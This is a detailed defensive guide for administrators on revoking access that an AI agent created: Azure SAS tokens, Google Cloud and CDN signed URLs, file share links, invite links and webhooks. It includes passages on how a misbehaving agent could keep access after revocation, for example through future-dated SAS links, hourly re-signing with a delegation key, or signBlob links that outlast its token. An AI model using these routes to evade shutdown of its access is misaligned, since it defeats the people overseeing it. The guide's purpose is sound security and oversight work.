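The researchers first published a SAS on 20 July 2020, with an expiry date of 5 October 2021. It expired as intended, and the next day somebody replaced it with one that lasted until 6 October 2051, presumably to avoid renewing it again.

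Wiz, a cloud security company, found the link while scanning the internet for exposed storage, and reported it on 22 June 2023. Microsoft disabled it two days later. Microsoft (2023) says it revoked the SAS and blocked external access to the storage account, but doesn't say how. An account SAS can't have a stored access policy, and disabling the researcher's own account wouldn't have revoked the link, so Microsoft probably had to rotate the account key or turn off account-key access.

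Microsoft's scanner for public repositories had detected this URL earlier, but the system wrongly marked the finding as a false positive. Microsoft found that no customer data had been exposed and that the backups belonged to two former employees.

Trend Micro's *ZDI-23-1527 and ZDI-23-1528* describes another such case at Microsoft, in which overly permissive SAS tokens affected releases of PC Manager, the company's Windows utility.

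### What Microsoft has changed since

After the exposure, Microsoft fixed the scanner and expanded the SAS detection it provides to GitHub so that it now looks for any SAS with an excessive lifetime or permissions. Microsoft also recommended that every SAS last one hour or less.

Administrators can now enforce a limit of this kind. In 2023 Microsoft presented the SAS expiration policy, a setting on the storage account, as a way to detect long-lived links. Microsoft's *Configure an expiration policy for shared access signatures* now describes a Block option, which refuses any request whose SAS is valid for longer than the limit or has no start time. A one-hour limit would have blocked the link that ran until 2051. Azure applies the rule when somebody uses the link, so it should also stop links that an agent signed before the administrator turned it on.

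But the default is still to log and allow such requests. Block doesn't apply to a service SAS with a stored access policy, or to a user delegation SAS used through the HDFS endpoint, an interface for big-data software. On some older storage accounts, the administrator has to rotate both account keys before setting any limit.

The policy measures the time between a link's start and its expiry, which leaves two gaps that a misbehaving agent could use. Software with the account key could sign a one-hour link that starts next year. The policy also doesn't shorten the life of a user delegation key, so an agent with a seven-day key could sign a new one-hour link every hour for a week. Short links limit the damage from a leaked copy, but they don't stop an agent that still has its key from signing more.

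In January 2026, Microsoft extended user delegation SAS from blobs to tables, file shares and queues, as ellievail announced in *User delegation SAS for Azure Tables, Azure Files, and Azure Queues* (2026) on the company's storage blog. At launch, developers had to call Azure's web API directly to use it with tables, because Microsoft's programming libraries didn't yet support it. Some of Microsoft's reference pages still list only blob storage, so an agent's developer could wrongly conclude that a queue or file share requires the account key. Since April, issuers can also limit a user delegation SAS to blobs whose names begin with a given prefix, much like sharing one folder instead of the whole container.

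An issuer can now tie a user delegation SAS to one person, a feature Microsoft released as a public preview in February 2026. The issuer names an Entra identity in the SAS, and the recipient has to sign in as that identity to use it (ellievail, 2026, *Restrict usage of user delegation SAS to an Entra ID identity*). Such a link is no longer a bearer capability, because nobody else can use a copy. The recipient can belong to another organisation if an administrator enables a cross-tenant setting on the storage account. Microsoft's *Create a user delegation SAS for Azure Blob, Azure Files* now recommends these user-bound links to prevent unintended use.

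Two older SAS parameters, saoid and suoid, also name a user, so they are easy to confuse with this feature. Microsoft designed them for clusters where many users share data-processing software. They affect file ownership, permission checks and logs, but Microsoft doesn't describe them as requiring the holder to sign in.

### The auditor's link at 09:30

The administrator can identify the kind of SAS from the link. A user delegation SAS has a skoid parameter, which also identifies the agent. A service SAS with a stored access policy has an si parameter containing the policy's name. If a SAS has neither parameter, it was signed with an account key and has no stored access policy.

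| Action at 09:30 | User delegation SAS | Service SAS with a stored access policy | Other SAS signed with the account key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop the agent or revoke its OAuth token | Works until it expires | Works until it expires | Works until it expires |
| Disable or delete the agent's Entra identity | Undocumented | Works until it expires | Works until it expires |
| Remove the identity's access to the data | Stops after a delay | Works until it expires | Works until it expires |
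| Revoke the account's user delegation keys | Stops after a delay | Works until it expires | Works until it expires |
| Delete the stored access policy | No effect | Stops | No effect |
| Rotate the account key that signed the link | No effect | Stops | Stops |
| Turn off account-key access | No effect | Stops | Stops |

The auditor in the example has a user delegation SAS. If the administrator only revokes the agent's OAuth token, the link works for almost seven more days. It is better to disable the agent's identity, so that the agent can't get another token, and remove its access to sales-data. About 10 minutes later, the administrator should open the link to confirm that it fails.

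If the link still works then, or if the agent may get its roles back before 7 December, the administrator should also revoke the storage account's delegation keys. This also breaks other people's links. If only the reporting agent uses the account, it is better to revoke the keys straight away.

If the agent had signed the auditor's link with the account key, the administrator should rotate that key even if deleting a stored access policy would cancel the link, because the agent's software might still have a copy of the key.

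## What happens to signed URLs on Google Cloud and on content delivery networks?

On Cloud Storage, Google's counterpart to S3, the key that signs a link usually belongs to a service account, which is an account for software instead of a person. An agent can sign with its own service account or ask Google to sign with a different one. If a different account signed the link, the link will keep working even after an administrator deletes the agent's account. Links on content delivery networks are even less tied to the agent's account, because the keys that sign them don't belong to any account.

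### Three ways to sign a Cloud Storage URL

The reporting agent's Google link lets a supplier upload its delivery figures as deliveries.csv. Suppose the agent's software creates the link at 09:20 UTC on 30 November and sets it to last seven days, the longest Cloud Storage allows. The link's format closely resembles AWS's Signature Version 4, with parameter names such as X-Goog-Expires in place of X-Amz-Expires. The software can obtain the signature in three ways.

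The simplest is a downloaded service account key. A service account can have up to ten customer-managed key pairs. Google stores only the public half of each, and the agent's software uses the private half to sign links on its own machine. Google Cloud states that a signed URL works until it expires or somebody rotates the key that signed it, so deleting the key ends every link it signed. These keys never expire by default. An administrator can make new keys expire after a set number of hours, which should also limit how long their links last, but the setting doesn't affect existing keys.

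Every service account also has a key pair that Google manages, and the private key never leaves Google. The agent's software sends the text to be signed to an operation called signBlob, which returns a signature. This leaves no key file to steal, but it also means the administrator can't cancel a link by deleting the key.

Google rotates these keys on its own schedule. Google Cloud's *Create signatures* warns that, as a result, a signature with a stated life of more than 12 hours will work for at least 12 hours but may fail at any point after that. If the supplier's seven-day link was signed this way and nobody revokes anything, it will work until 21:20 on 30 November, but it may fail as early as the next morning instead of lasting until 7 December. The agent can't work out the real end date because Google phases each new key in gradually. For revocation, the administrator should still assume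 that the link lasts the full week.

The remaining option is an HMAC key, which works much like an AWS access key. According to Google Cloud's *HMAC keys*, a deleted key becomes invalid immediately and cannot be recovered. If the administrator deletes the service account instead, its HMAC keys may keep working for up to 5 minutes. If somebody undeletes the account, the keys become usable again, and presumably so do unexpired links signed with them.

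HMAC keys can also belong to a person's account, which matters if the agent works through an employee's login. Traxler (2024), in *The Unauditable, Unmanageable HMAC Keys in Google Cloud*, found that administrators couldn't list or delete another user's HMAC keys. Suspending the user blocked requests signed with the key, but reactivating the account made the same signatures work again until they expired. Removing and restoring the user's roles had the same effect, and changing the password didn't block the requests. Traxler tested signed request headers instead of URLs, but the signing method is the same.

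Google closed Traxler's report as intended behaviour, but its documentation describes a setting, restrictAuthTypes, that stops people from creating or activating HMAC keys. It also describes a usage metric that shows which keys are still used to sign requests.

### What the signing account must be able to do

Cloud Storage carries out the request with the signing account's permissions, whichever key signed the link. If that account can't write to the bucket when the supplier uploads the file, the upload fails.

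The signing account's permissions also determine whether the supplier can replace a file. According to Google Cloud's *V4 signing process with Cloud Storage tools*, an account needs only the Storage Object Creator role to sign upload links for new files, but it also needs permission to delete files if an upload might overwrite one. If the account has only the Creator role, the link is close to single-use, because nobody can use it to replace deliveries.csv once the file exists. An administrator worried about tampering can remove the delete permission and still allow first uploads.

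Signed URLs can stop working because of a problem with the keys that Google stores, as happened in 2015. Google Cloud (2015) reported that a configuration change had mistakenly given some customers' service accounts extra key pairs with limited lifetimes. When those began to expire, the system that verifies signed URLs treated their presence as an error and refused every signed URL from the affected accounts, even though the customers' own keys were fine. About 18% of projects that used signed URLs got errors, most of them over roughly three hours, until engineers removed the expired keys.

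### When another account signs for the agent

Suppose the agent's own service account, report-agent, has no access to the bucket. It can ask Google to sign as a second account, link-signer, which does have access. Google calls this impersonation, and its command-line tool has an option for it. The process has five steps:

1. The agent's software gets an OAuth access token for report-agent, which lasts one hour by default.
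2. It writes the terms of the link and names link-signer as the signer.
3. It sends the text to signBlob with the token. Google checks that report-agent has permission to sign as link-signer, which usually comes from a role called Service Account Token Creator.
4. Google signs the text with link-signer's key and returns the signature.
5. When the supplier uploads the file, Cloud Storage checks the signature against link-signer's public key and checks link-signer's access to the bucket.

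Deleting report-agent at 09:30 stops the agent from getting more signatures, but the supplier's link keeps working because the last step doesn't involve the agent's account. Removing report-agent's right to impersonate link-signer has the same result but lets the agent continue its other work.

Removing link-signer's access to the bucket stops the link and every other link to that bucket that link-signer has signed, including links for other agents. As on Azure, restoring the access makes unexpired links work again.

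Disabling link-signer probably stops the link as well, but the evidence is indirect. Deleting an account also removes its HMAC keys, so Google Cloud advises customers to disable the account first and confirm that their traffic is unaffected. That check would be useless if a disabled account's HMAC keys still worked. Traxler's results for suspended users support the same conclusion. Both cases involve HMAC keys, however, and the supplier's link has an RSA signature from signBlob, so the administrator should test whether disabling the account stops the link.

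Signing through signBlob also lets a short-lived token create links that outlast it. On S3, a link signed in a one-hour session stops working when the session ends. On Cloud Storage, software whose token expires at 10:00 can request a signature at 09:59 and get a link that works for at least 12 hours. Google Cloud forbids programs from using a short-lived token to get another token for the same account, because a thief could then renew a stolen token indefinitely. But a service account can still sign URLs as itself, so a thief could use its token to create links that last for days.

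| Action at 09:30 | Link signed with report-agent's downloaded key | Link signed with report-agent's HMAC key | Link signed as link-signer through signBlob |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop the agent's process | Works until it expires | Works until it expires | Works for at least 12 hours after signing |
| Delete the signing key | Stops | Stops | Not possible |
| Disable report-agent | Probably stops | Probably stops | No effect |
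| Remove report-agent's right to impersonate link-signer | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Disable link-signer | No effect | No effect | Probably stops |
| Remove the signing account's access to the bucket | Stops | Stops | Stops |

The administrator has to test the supplier's upload link with a real PUT request, because the link authorises only PUT. Opening it in a browser sends a GET request, which fails even when the link still works. The PUT request may replace the supplier's file if the signing account is allowed to overwrite it, so it is safer to copy the file first.

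### Uploads that have already started

Large uploads often fail partway, so Cloud Storage lets a client send a file in several requests and resume after an interruption. The first request opens an upload session, and Cloud Storage returns a session URI, the address to which the client sends the data. Google Cloud warns that anyone who has this address can upload to it without signing anything. The session URI is therefore a second bearer capability, and it lasts one week unless somebody cancels it.

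A signed URL that lasts 15 minutes can open an upload session that lasts a week, because only the first request uses the signed URL. If the supplier starts an upload at 09:19 on 7 December, one minute before the URL expires, the upload can continue until 09:19 on 14 December.

Google doesn't state whether a session also survives the deletion of the signing key. It probably does, since the later requests have no signature for Cloud Storage to check. The effect of removing permissions is also unclear. Google Cloud's *Perform resumable uploads* says that resuming an upload may fail in rare cases because permissions on the bucket have changed. This suggests that Cloud Storage checks permissions at some point after a session begins, but doesn't guarantee that removing them will end the session. The administrator should assume that an open session survives both actions.

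The documented way to cancel a session is to send a DELETE request to the session URI, so the administrator needs a copy of that URI. If the agent started the session, the URI may be in the agent's logs. If the supplier started it with the signed URL, the supplier's software may have the only copy.

A session URI is less dangerous than an upload link in some respects. It can create only one file, and an unfinished upload doesn't appear in the bucket or replace anything. Nobody can change data that Cloud Storage has already saved, but someone who gets the URI partway through an upload could supply the rest of the file. The original uploader can detect this by asking Cloud Storage to compare the finished file with a checksum.

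Agents may well give out session URIs without signing a URL. Google considers signed URLs generally unnecessary for resumable uploads, and suggests that a server open the session and send the session URI to the client. An agent that follows this advice can give the supplier a week of access using a one-hour token, and there is no signing key to delete afterwards.

### How quickly a deleted key stops working

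In May 2026 the security company Aikido published measurements of how long deleted Google credentials keep working. Leon ran ten trials over two days for *Google API keys keep working after you delete them*. In each, he created an API key, deleted it, and sent three to five requests per second until Google had refused them all for several minutes. The keys worked for a median of about 16 minutes after deletion, with a range of nearly 8 to nearly 23.

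The success rate of requests made with a deleted key varied unpredictably. One minute after deletion, it was 79% in one trial and 5% in another. It also varied by region, which suggests that a deletion reaches some of Google's servers well before others. A single refused request therefore doesn't prove that a key has stopped working. Leon reported the delay to Google, which closed the report as "won't fix".

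Leon also tested service account keys, which stopped working about 5 seconds after deletion. This is the relevant figure for a link signed with a downloaded key, but Leon doesn't report testing signed URLs, and Cloud Storage could take longer to reject links signed with a deleted key. The 23-minute figure is for API keys, which are strings that programs send to services such as Gemini or Maps and can't sign Cloud Storage links. Neither figure applies to signBlob links, because the administrator can't delete the key that signed them.

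Deleting a service account key also doesn't cancel access tokens that the agent's software has already obtained with it. If the software got a token at 09:00 and the administrator deletes the key at 09:30, the software may be able to request signBlob signatures until 10:00. Removing its permission to use signBlob prevents this.

### Links on content delivery networks

A content delivery network (CDN) is a group of servers in many places that keep copies of a website's files close to the people who download them. Suppose the company publishes its reports at reports.example.com through Cloud CDN, Google's network, and the agent signs links to them. An administrator has registered a 128-bit secret key, named reports-key, with the site's backend, which is the bucket or server that supplies the files. The agent's software has a copy of the key. To sign a link, it adds an expiry time and the key's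 name to the address, then computes an HMAC over the result:

```
text = https://reports.example.com/weekly.pdf?Expires=1796635200&KeyName=reports-key
signature = HMAC-SHA1(secret key, text)
```

The number after Expires is 09:20 UTC on 7 December 2026, written as the number of seconds since the start of 1970. Cloud CDN checks the link with its own copy of reports-key.

A Cloud CDN signed URL doesn't identify the agent or any other account. The sample code in Google Cloud's *Use signed URLs* takes only an address, a key, the key's name and an expiry time, although the page's introduction tells issuers to specify an account with permission to make the request, which is how Cloud Storage links work. Cloud CDN also reads the bucket through its own service account, which doesn't appear in the project's list of service accounts.

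Deleting the agent's identity at 09:30 therefore has no effect on its CDN links, and the agent can still issue new ones if its software has the key. If the agent signed an address prefix such as /reports/ instead of a single file, the link will also open next week's report.

To stop the links, the administrator has to delete reports-key from the backend. This breaks every link signed with that key, whether the reporting agent, another agent or the company's own website issued it. Each backend can have only three keys, so a company with dozens of agents can't give each one its own. With some notice, the administrator can first add a new key, move the other issuers to it and reissue their links, but may not have time if the agent is misbehaving. Each backend also has its own set of keys, so if somebody registered the same key with two backends, the administrator must delete it from both.

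CloudFront, AWS's content delivery network, uses public-key signatures instead. An administrator uploads the public key to CloudFront, adds it to a key group, and attaches the group to a distribution, which is CloudFront's configuration for a site. The agent's software signs the link with the private key and includes the public key's ID. CloudFront checks the signature, the expiry time and any limit on the holder's IP address, but doesn't check whether the signer has an AWS account or permission to read the file. A CloudFront link has no seven-day limit and can last for years.

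The methods that end an S3 presigned URL therefore don't work on a CloudFront link to the same file. Deactivating the agent's access key or denying its role in the bucket policy has no effect, because CloudFront usually fetches files from the bucket under its own identity. To end the link, the administrator has to remove the public key from the key group. If several distributions share that group, links signed with that key stop working on all of them.

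CloudFront requires signed links only where a distribution has a trusted signer, so detaching the key group removes that restriction and opens the files to anyone who knows the plain address. Adding a replacement key to the group before removing the old one is safer.

### What cached copies add

Both networks check the signature on every request made through a signed link, even if they have already cached the file. The link therefore stops working once the deletion of its signing key takes effect.

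Deleting the file is less reliable. By default, Cloud CDN can serve its cached copy for up to an hour without checking the backend, even if the file's caching instructions specify a shorter time. If Cloud CDN cached weekly.pdf at 09:29 and the administrator deletes the original at 09:30, people with valid links may be able to download it until 10:29. CloudFront's default is 24 hours when the file has no caching instructions. Blocking the network's access to the bucket has the same delay, because the network doesn't contact the bucket while it has a fresh copy.

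Cloud CDN passes requests that have no signature to the backend or answers them from a separate cache, instead of rejecting them. If the bucket is public, someone with a signed URL can therefore remove the signature and still get the file, whatever the administrator has done to the key, so Google tells customers to remove public access. A company that uses its own server as the backend must check signatures there too, and when it deletes a key, it must delete it from both that server and Cloud CDN.

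Administrators can also clear cached copies from either network, which CloudFront calls an invalidation. This is the better choice when other people's links depend on the same key. If the administrator deletes weekly.pdf and clears its cached copies, links to the company's other reports will keep working.

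## Do document share links and invite links stop working when the agent's account does?

Share links and invite links often keep working after the agent's account stops working. They are recorded capabilities, which depend on an entry that the service stores, and many have no expiry date. Revoking the agent's token normally leaves that entry in place. Deleting the agent's account may make the file inaccessible, which also stops the link. After deletion, a link to a file the agent owned stops working immediately on Google Drive and after about a month on OneDrive, but can keep working indefinitely on Dropbox.

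### What each service stores

The reporting agent shares its draft at 09:10 so that the sales team can read it. On Google Drive, its software does this by adding a permission to the file. Debian's *drive_v3.permissions.html*, a copy of Google's reference for programmers, lists the fields a permission can have. An open link needs only two:

```
type: anyone
role: reader
```

The type can also be a user, a group or a domain (everyone in one organisation), and the software must then specify which one. No field records who created the permission. The permission's ID identifies whoever receives access, which suggests that a file has only one "anyone" permission, no matter how many people or programs have asked for one. If so, an administrator who deletes it to undo the agent's sharing also cuts off readers who got the link from a colleague.

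OneDrive and SharePoint, Microsoft's services for personal and team files, also store a link as a permission on the file. The agent's software creates the link by calling createLink with a chosen scope. An "anonymous" link works for anyone without signing in. An "organization" link requires the holder to sign in to the company's Microsoft 365, and a "users" link works only for people the issuer chose, so neither is fully a bearer capability. Microsoft also records the application associated with the link, which Google's permission entry doesn't include.

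If an application already has a link of the same type for a file, Microsoft's createLink returns that link instead of creating a new one. Two agents that use the same application registration may therefore give out the same link, and cancelling it for one agent's recipients also cancels it for the other's.

Dropbox used to tie each link to the person who created it, so one file could have many links with different settings. It now ties links to the content and allows at most one view link and one edit link per file or folder. According to University of Michigan's *Dropbox*, the change reached new file links in October 2023, new folder links in November 2023 and existing links in late 2024. Old addresses redirect to the new ones. If old links to the same file had different settings, Dropbox applied the most restrictive.

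Box stores a share link in the file's own record, along with a setting that opens it to anyone, to people in the company, or only to people who already have access to the file.

### Why revoking the token doesn't remove the link

Google Drive checks the agent's OAuth token only when the agent's software makes a request. When the agent shares the draft at 09:10, Drive checks the token, checks that the account may share the file, and stores an "anyone" permission. If the administrator revokes the token at 09:30, the agent can't create more links, but the existing link still works. When a salesperson opens it at 09:40, the browser sends the file's address without the agent's token, and Drive returns the draft because the "anyone" permission is still in place.

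Microsoft's createLink documentation doesn't say that a link stops working when the application's token does. The only limits it mentions are an expiry time set by the application, an organisation's expiry policy, and removal by an owner of the file. Microsoft could in principle cancel an application's links when the application loses access, because it records the application associated with each link.

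Removing the agent's own access to the file, which does disable a presigned URL on S3, shouldn't stop the link either. On Google Drive, the agent's access and the "anyone" access are separate permissions on the file, and deleting one leaves the other.

The holder of a surviving link can also see later changes to the file. Microsoft's links normally open the current version, so a link the agent shared for an early draft will show figures added a month later.

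### What happens when the account is suspended, deleted or emptied

The table covers an open link to a file that the agent's account owns. "Probably" marks an inference from how the service stores links or treats shared files.

| Action | Google Drive | OneDrive | Dropbox | Box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revoke the app's token | Probably keeps working | Probably keeps working | Probably keeps working | Probably keeps working |
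| Suspend the account | Probably keeps working | Probably keeps working | Keeps working | Appears to stop |
| Delete the account without transferring its files | Stops, but probably returns if somebody restores the account within 20 days | Probably works for 30 days by default, then stops | Keeps working while the content remains shared | Stops |
| Transfer the files to somebody else | Keeps working | Unclear for anonymous links | Probably keeps working | May fail during the transfer, then probably works |

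When an administrator suspends a Google account, people who already have access to its shared documents keep it, according to Google's *Suspend a user temporarily*. The page refers to "collaborators" and doesn't mention open links. Under Stanford University's rules, described in *How to Retain Google Drive Files After Collaborators Leave the University*, links to a suspended account's files stop working after 180 days, so they presumably work until then. Other organisations may have no such cutoff.

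Deleting the agent's account stops share links more effectively on Google. Google's *Delete or remove a user from your organization* says that Google keeps files for 20 days after their owner is deleted, but that nobody can open them unless an administrator restores the user. A share link to one of those files therefore doesn't work, even if its permission still exists.

This applies only to organisations that have verified their web domain with Google. If an organisation has verified only an email address, removing a user converts the account to an ordinary consumer account, which keeps its files unless the administrator transfers them first. The organisation can no longer manage those files. For an agent's account, this is about the worst outcome, because the share link probably still works and the administrator can no longer remove it. Dropbox has a similar option, which converts a team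 account to an individual one that keeps some of its files.

Microsoft's *OneDrive retention and deletion* says that only deleting the agent's account, not blocking it from signing in, starts the deletion of its OneDrive files. Microsoft then keeps the agent's OneDrive for 30 days by default, and other users can still open shared content during that time. If the administrator deletes the account on 30 November, the sales team's link should therefore work until about 30 December. Microsoft then moves the OneDrive to a recycle bin for 93 days, where nobody can open the shared files.

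Those 30 days can pass without anybody looking at the files. Microsoft normally emails the deleted user's manager and gives them access, but an agent's account may not have a manager on record. If it doesn't, and the company hasn't named a secondary owner, nobody gets a warning. A retention policy or legal hold can preserve the OneDrive for longer.

Removing the agent's Microsoft 365 licence takes effect even more slowly. According to Microsoft's *Manage unlicensed OneDrive user accounts*, the OneDrive becomes read-only on day 60 and inaccessible on day 93. For a licence removed on 30 November 2026, those dates are 29 January and 3 March 2027. Education and some US government customers are exempt from these changes.

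Dropbox states its position most clearly. A suspended member's shared links still work, and Dropbox's *Admins* says that view and edit links created by a deleted member remain active as long as the content itself is still shared. Deleting a member used to disable that member's links, and some old forum posts still say it does. An administrator who relies on those posts could delete the agent's account and wrongly assume that its links no longer work.

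Box seems to be the strictest of the four, though the evidence on suspension comes from customers. University of Illinois' *U of I Box Account Deactivations* says reactivating an inactive account recovers its share links, which implies the links had stopped working. A reply in Bhanuaji's Box forum thread, *Restore Files from a folder shared from an inactivated email*, says the contents of a deactivated account are no longer accessible. Restoring the account can make an old link work again, as with the Azure and Google Cloud links described earlier.

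Box does not delete a user who still has files unless an administrator forces the deletion, which also deletes the files. Box recommends moving the files to another account first.

### Saving the files can save the links

Administrators often transfer an agent's files before deleting its account, since few companies want to lose the work. On Google Drive, a transfer doesn't change who has access, as *Transfer Drive files to a new owner* explains. If the administrator transfers the draft while deleting the agent's account, Google suspends the account until the transfer finishes, then deletes the account. The draft then has a new owner, and the link keeps working.

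Google's default makes this more likely. When an administrator chooses to transfer a deleted user's Drive files, the transfer leaves out files that aren't shared with anyone unless the administrator opts to include them. The default transfer therefore covers the files most likely to have open links.

If an administrator transfers the agent's files without deleting its account, the agent's account can still edit those files until an administrator changes its permissions or deletes the account. If the administrator later restores the agent with new credentials, the agent can edit the draft again and may be able to share it again.

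On OneDrive, the manager who inherits the files can tick "Keep sharing with the same people" when moving them. Microsoft's *Simplified file transfer for departing employees* describes this as preserving collaborators' access, but doesn't cover anonymous links, which aren't tied to particular people. The manager also can't see which files are shared outside the company. It seems safer to leave the box unticked for an agent's files and share them again with the people who need them.

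Dropbox allows only one transfer of a deleted member's files and has no way to undo it. On Box, shared content may be inaccessible during a transfer. A link that fails during that time may work again once the transfer finishes, so the administrator should retest it then.

### Links to files the agent could only edit

Agents often work on other people's files. Suppose the draft belongs to the sales manager, who gave the agent permission to edit it. On Google Drive, editors can normally share a file unless its owner has turned this off, so the agent can still create an open link. But editors whose access has an expiry date can't share the file at all.

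Deleting the agent's account doesn't affect the sales manager's file, so the link to it keeps working. Google says that files owned by other users remain after a deletion, and so do files in shared drives, which belong to the organisation. The University of Illinois says that deactivating a Box account doesn't affect data owned by active accounts or stored in team folders. On Microsoft's services, the 30-day period applies to the agent's own OneDrive, so it shouldn't affect a link to a file in a colleague's OneDrive or on a SharePoint site.

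Deleting the agent's account therefore removes links to files that only the agent owned, but leaves links to files that other people still use, which are often more sensitive.

Sharing a folder makes the problem larger because Google Drive applies the folder's permissions to everything inside it, including files added later. If the agent shared the whole sales folder at 09:10, a colleague who saves a price list there in January also shares it with everyone who has the folder link.

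### Expiry dates and how to remove a link

| Service | Can an open link have an expiry date? | Request that removes it |
|---|---|---|
| Google Drive | No | DELETE files/{file ID}/permissions/{permission ID} |
| OneDrive and SharePoint | Yes, but it has none by default | DELETE drives/{drive ID}/items/{item ID}/permissions/{permission ID} |
| Dropbox | Yes, if somebody sets one | POST sharing/revoke_shared_link, with the link's address |
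| Box | Yes, if somebody sets one | PUT files/{file ID}, with shared_link set to null |

Google lets an issuer set an expiry date of up to a year, but only on permissions for a user or a group. An "anyone" permission, which gives the widest access, can't have an expiry date, so the one the agent created lasts until somebody removes it or the file becomes unavailable. An administrator can prevent new "anyone" permissions by blocking sharing outside the organisation.

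To remove a Google file permission, a clean-up script lists the file's permissions to find the right ID, deletes that permission, and lists them again to check. Google warns that if two programs change a file's permissions at the same time, only the last change applies, so a script that runs many deletions at once could miss some. If a file in a shared drive inherited its permission from a folder, the script has to remove the permission from the folder instead.

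Google's option for acting as a domain administrator works only for shared drives, so a request to remove a link from a file in the agent's personal Drive has to come from an account that can manage that file's sharing. It is therefore easier to remove the links before deleting the agent's account, or to transfer the files and have the new owner remove the links.

Microsoft gives administrators more control over expiry. Its services allow anonymous links by default, but an administrator can require them to expire within a set number of days. *Tenant level sharelink expiration policies* (Michev, 2024) gives the maximum as 730 days. A new limit also applies to existing links, unless they already expire sooner. An administrator who can't find an agent's links can therefore still make them expire, though the limit also applies to everyone else's links.

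Links that work for everyone in the company had no comparable limit until March 2026, when Microsoft began to introduce an expiry policy for them (Office 365 IT Pros, *SharePoint Online Clamps Down on Company-Wide Sharing Links*, 2026). An administrator has to configure the policy with PowerShell, Microsoft's command-line tool, because the SharePoint admin centre has no control for it. Without the policy, company-wide links expire only if their creator sets a date.

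Turning off external sharing altogether is faster. Guests usually lose access within an hour, but they regain it if the administrator turns external sharing back on.

### Invite links

An invite link lets its holder join a workspace, group or project. Like a share link, it depends on a record the service stores, but using it creates a second record for the new person's membership.

| Service | How long an invite lasts | How many people can use it |
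|---|---|---|
| Slack invite link | Usually 30 days | Up to 400 |
| Discord invite created by a program | 24 hours by default; the program can choose up to 7 days, or no expiry | No limit by default; the program can set one of up to 100 |
| Telegram invite link created by a bot | No expiry unless the bot sets one | No limit unless the bot sets one, between 1 and 99,999 |
| GitHub repository invitation | 7 days | One named person |

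A GitHub invitation is the least risky of these because it goes to a particular person and soon expires. A Telegram link with the default settings is the riskiest because, if an agent posts one publicly, anyone can join the group until somebody revokes the link. Discord invites expire after a day by default, which limits the damage from a forgotten one, but an agent can request an invite that never expires.

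The administrator shouldn't assume that removing the inviter cancels the invite on any of these services, because the invite and the inviter's account are separate records. An administrator who knows about the invite can easily cancel it directly. On Discord, anyone with permission to manage the server can delete an invite someone else created, and on GitHub, a repository administrator can cancel a pending invitation.

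A Telegram bot can revoke its own invite links only while it is an administrator of the group. If somebody removes the bot first, the group's owner has to revoke the links. It is better to have the bot revoke its links before removing it, provided the administrator still trusts its software to do so.

### People who have already joined

Cancelling an invite stops new people from joining, but doesn't remove anyone who has already used it. If the freelance designer forwards the agent's chat invite to two friends, and all three join by 09:25, cancelling the invite at 09:30 leaves three new members in the workspace. They can read what other members can read, often including messages from before they joined. The administrator has to remove each person separately.

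New members may also be able to invite others. On Discord, ordinary members can create invites by default, so one of the friends could create a new invite at 09:28 under their own name, and its record would not mention the agent. Discord offers temporary membership, which ends when the person disconnects unless somebody has given them a role, but the issuer has to choose it when creating the invite.

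Document services have the same problem when they turn recipients into guests. If a company has connected SharePoint to Microsoft Entra's guest system, sharing a file with an outsider always creates a guest account in the company's directory. One of Microsoft's stricter sharing settings limits sharing to "existing guests", meaning people already in that directory. An outsider whom the agent invited in November would still qualify in March, after the administrator had removed the agent and switched to this setting. Administrators can limit this without tracking who invited whom by making guests' access to a site or OneDrive expire after a set number of days.

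### The reporting agent's draft and invite at 09:30

The effect of cutting off the agent depends heavily on whether it was using its own account or somebody else's.

Suppose first that the agent works through a sales analyst's Google account. The analyst approved the agent's access through OAuth, and the agent shared the draft by link from the analyst's Drive and created the chat invite in the analyst's name. At 09:30 the administrator revokes the agent's token. The agent can no longer access the Drive, but the link and the invite still work.

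Suspending the analyst's account would stop an innocent employee from working and probably wouldn't disable the link. The file's permission doesn't show whether the analyst or the agent created it, although an audit record might. The practical remedy is to ask the analyst which files should be open to anyone, remove the "anyone" permission from the rest, and cancel the invite. This is easier on OneDrive, where the application field distinguishes links the agent's application created from those the analyst made in a browser.

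If the agent has its own account and owns the draft, revoking its token still leaves the link working, but the administrator can also suspend or delete the account without disrupting anybody's job. On Google Drive, deleting the account without transferring its files stops the link, but the company loses the draft after 20 days. Transferring the draft to the analyst saves it but also keeps the link working. To save the draft and stop the link, the administrator can remove the link before transferring the file, then share the draft with the sales team by name.

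Google says that a user who is in a Google Chat conversation when an administrator suspends their account can keep participating until that session ends. An agent suspended during a conversation could therefore still post a link it had created earlier.

An agent's own account can also be easy to overlook. On Box, an application can have a service account separate from the account of the developer who set it up. According to a reply in *Effect of deleting/inactivating account that created App?* (2025), another thread on Box's forum, deleting the developer's account doesn't delete the application or change its collaborators. If the developer leaves the company and the administrator deletes only the developer's account, the agent can keep running and creating links.

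## What keeps running when the agent has set up a webhook?

"Webhook" can mean an address that lets outsiders send messages into a service, or a standing instruction that makes the service send data out. Revoking the agent's token usually leaves the outgoing kind in place, so a service can keep sending company data to an outside address after the agent has lost all access. The secret that proves a message is genuine has to be changed separately.

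| What the agent sets up | Who has it | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Incoming webhook URL | Anyone with a copy of the address | Posting into a channel or starting a workflow |
| Outgoing subscription | The service, which stores it | Whoever controls the destination receives data on each event |
| Signing secret | The service, the receiver and often the agent | Forging messages that the receiver will accept |

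### Incoming webhook URLs

Suppose the reporting agent also has a Slack webhook, so that a monitoring script can post alerts in the sales channel. Slack's *Sending messages using incoming webhooks* describes how an app gets one. The app asks for the incoming-webhook permission, and a user approves it and picks a channel. Slack then returns an access token and a webhook URL in the same response. To post an alert, the script sends a short message to the URL:

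```
POST https://hooks.slack.com/services/T00000000/B00000000/<secret>
{"text": "Sales data is late"}
```

The script doesn't need the access token, because the last part of the address is the secret. Anyone who has the address can post in that one channel under the app's name, but can't read messages or delete a post. That is still enough to send the sales team a convincing phishing link. Older webhooks are riskier because their settings let the sender choose a different name, icon and channel for each message, as Slack's *Legacy custom integrations incoming webhooks* explains.

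Discord gives a holder more control. Without logging in, the holder can choose a name and picture for each message, edit or delete the webhook's earlier messages, and delete the webhook itself. An administrator can also cancel the webhook this way, by sending one DELETE request to its URL.

Microsoft's Power Automate runs automated workflows, called flows, and can start one when it receives a web request. If the issuer allows anyone to trigger the flow, the address contains a signature, much like a SAS but with no expiry time. The flow's steps run with the accounts its author connected, so a stranger with the address might be able to add rows to a company spreadsheet or send email from an employee's mailbox. The stranger would also receive any response the flow returns.

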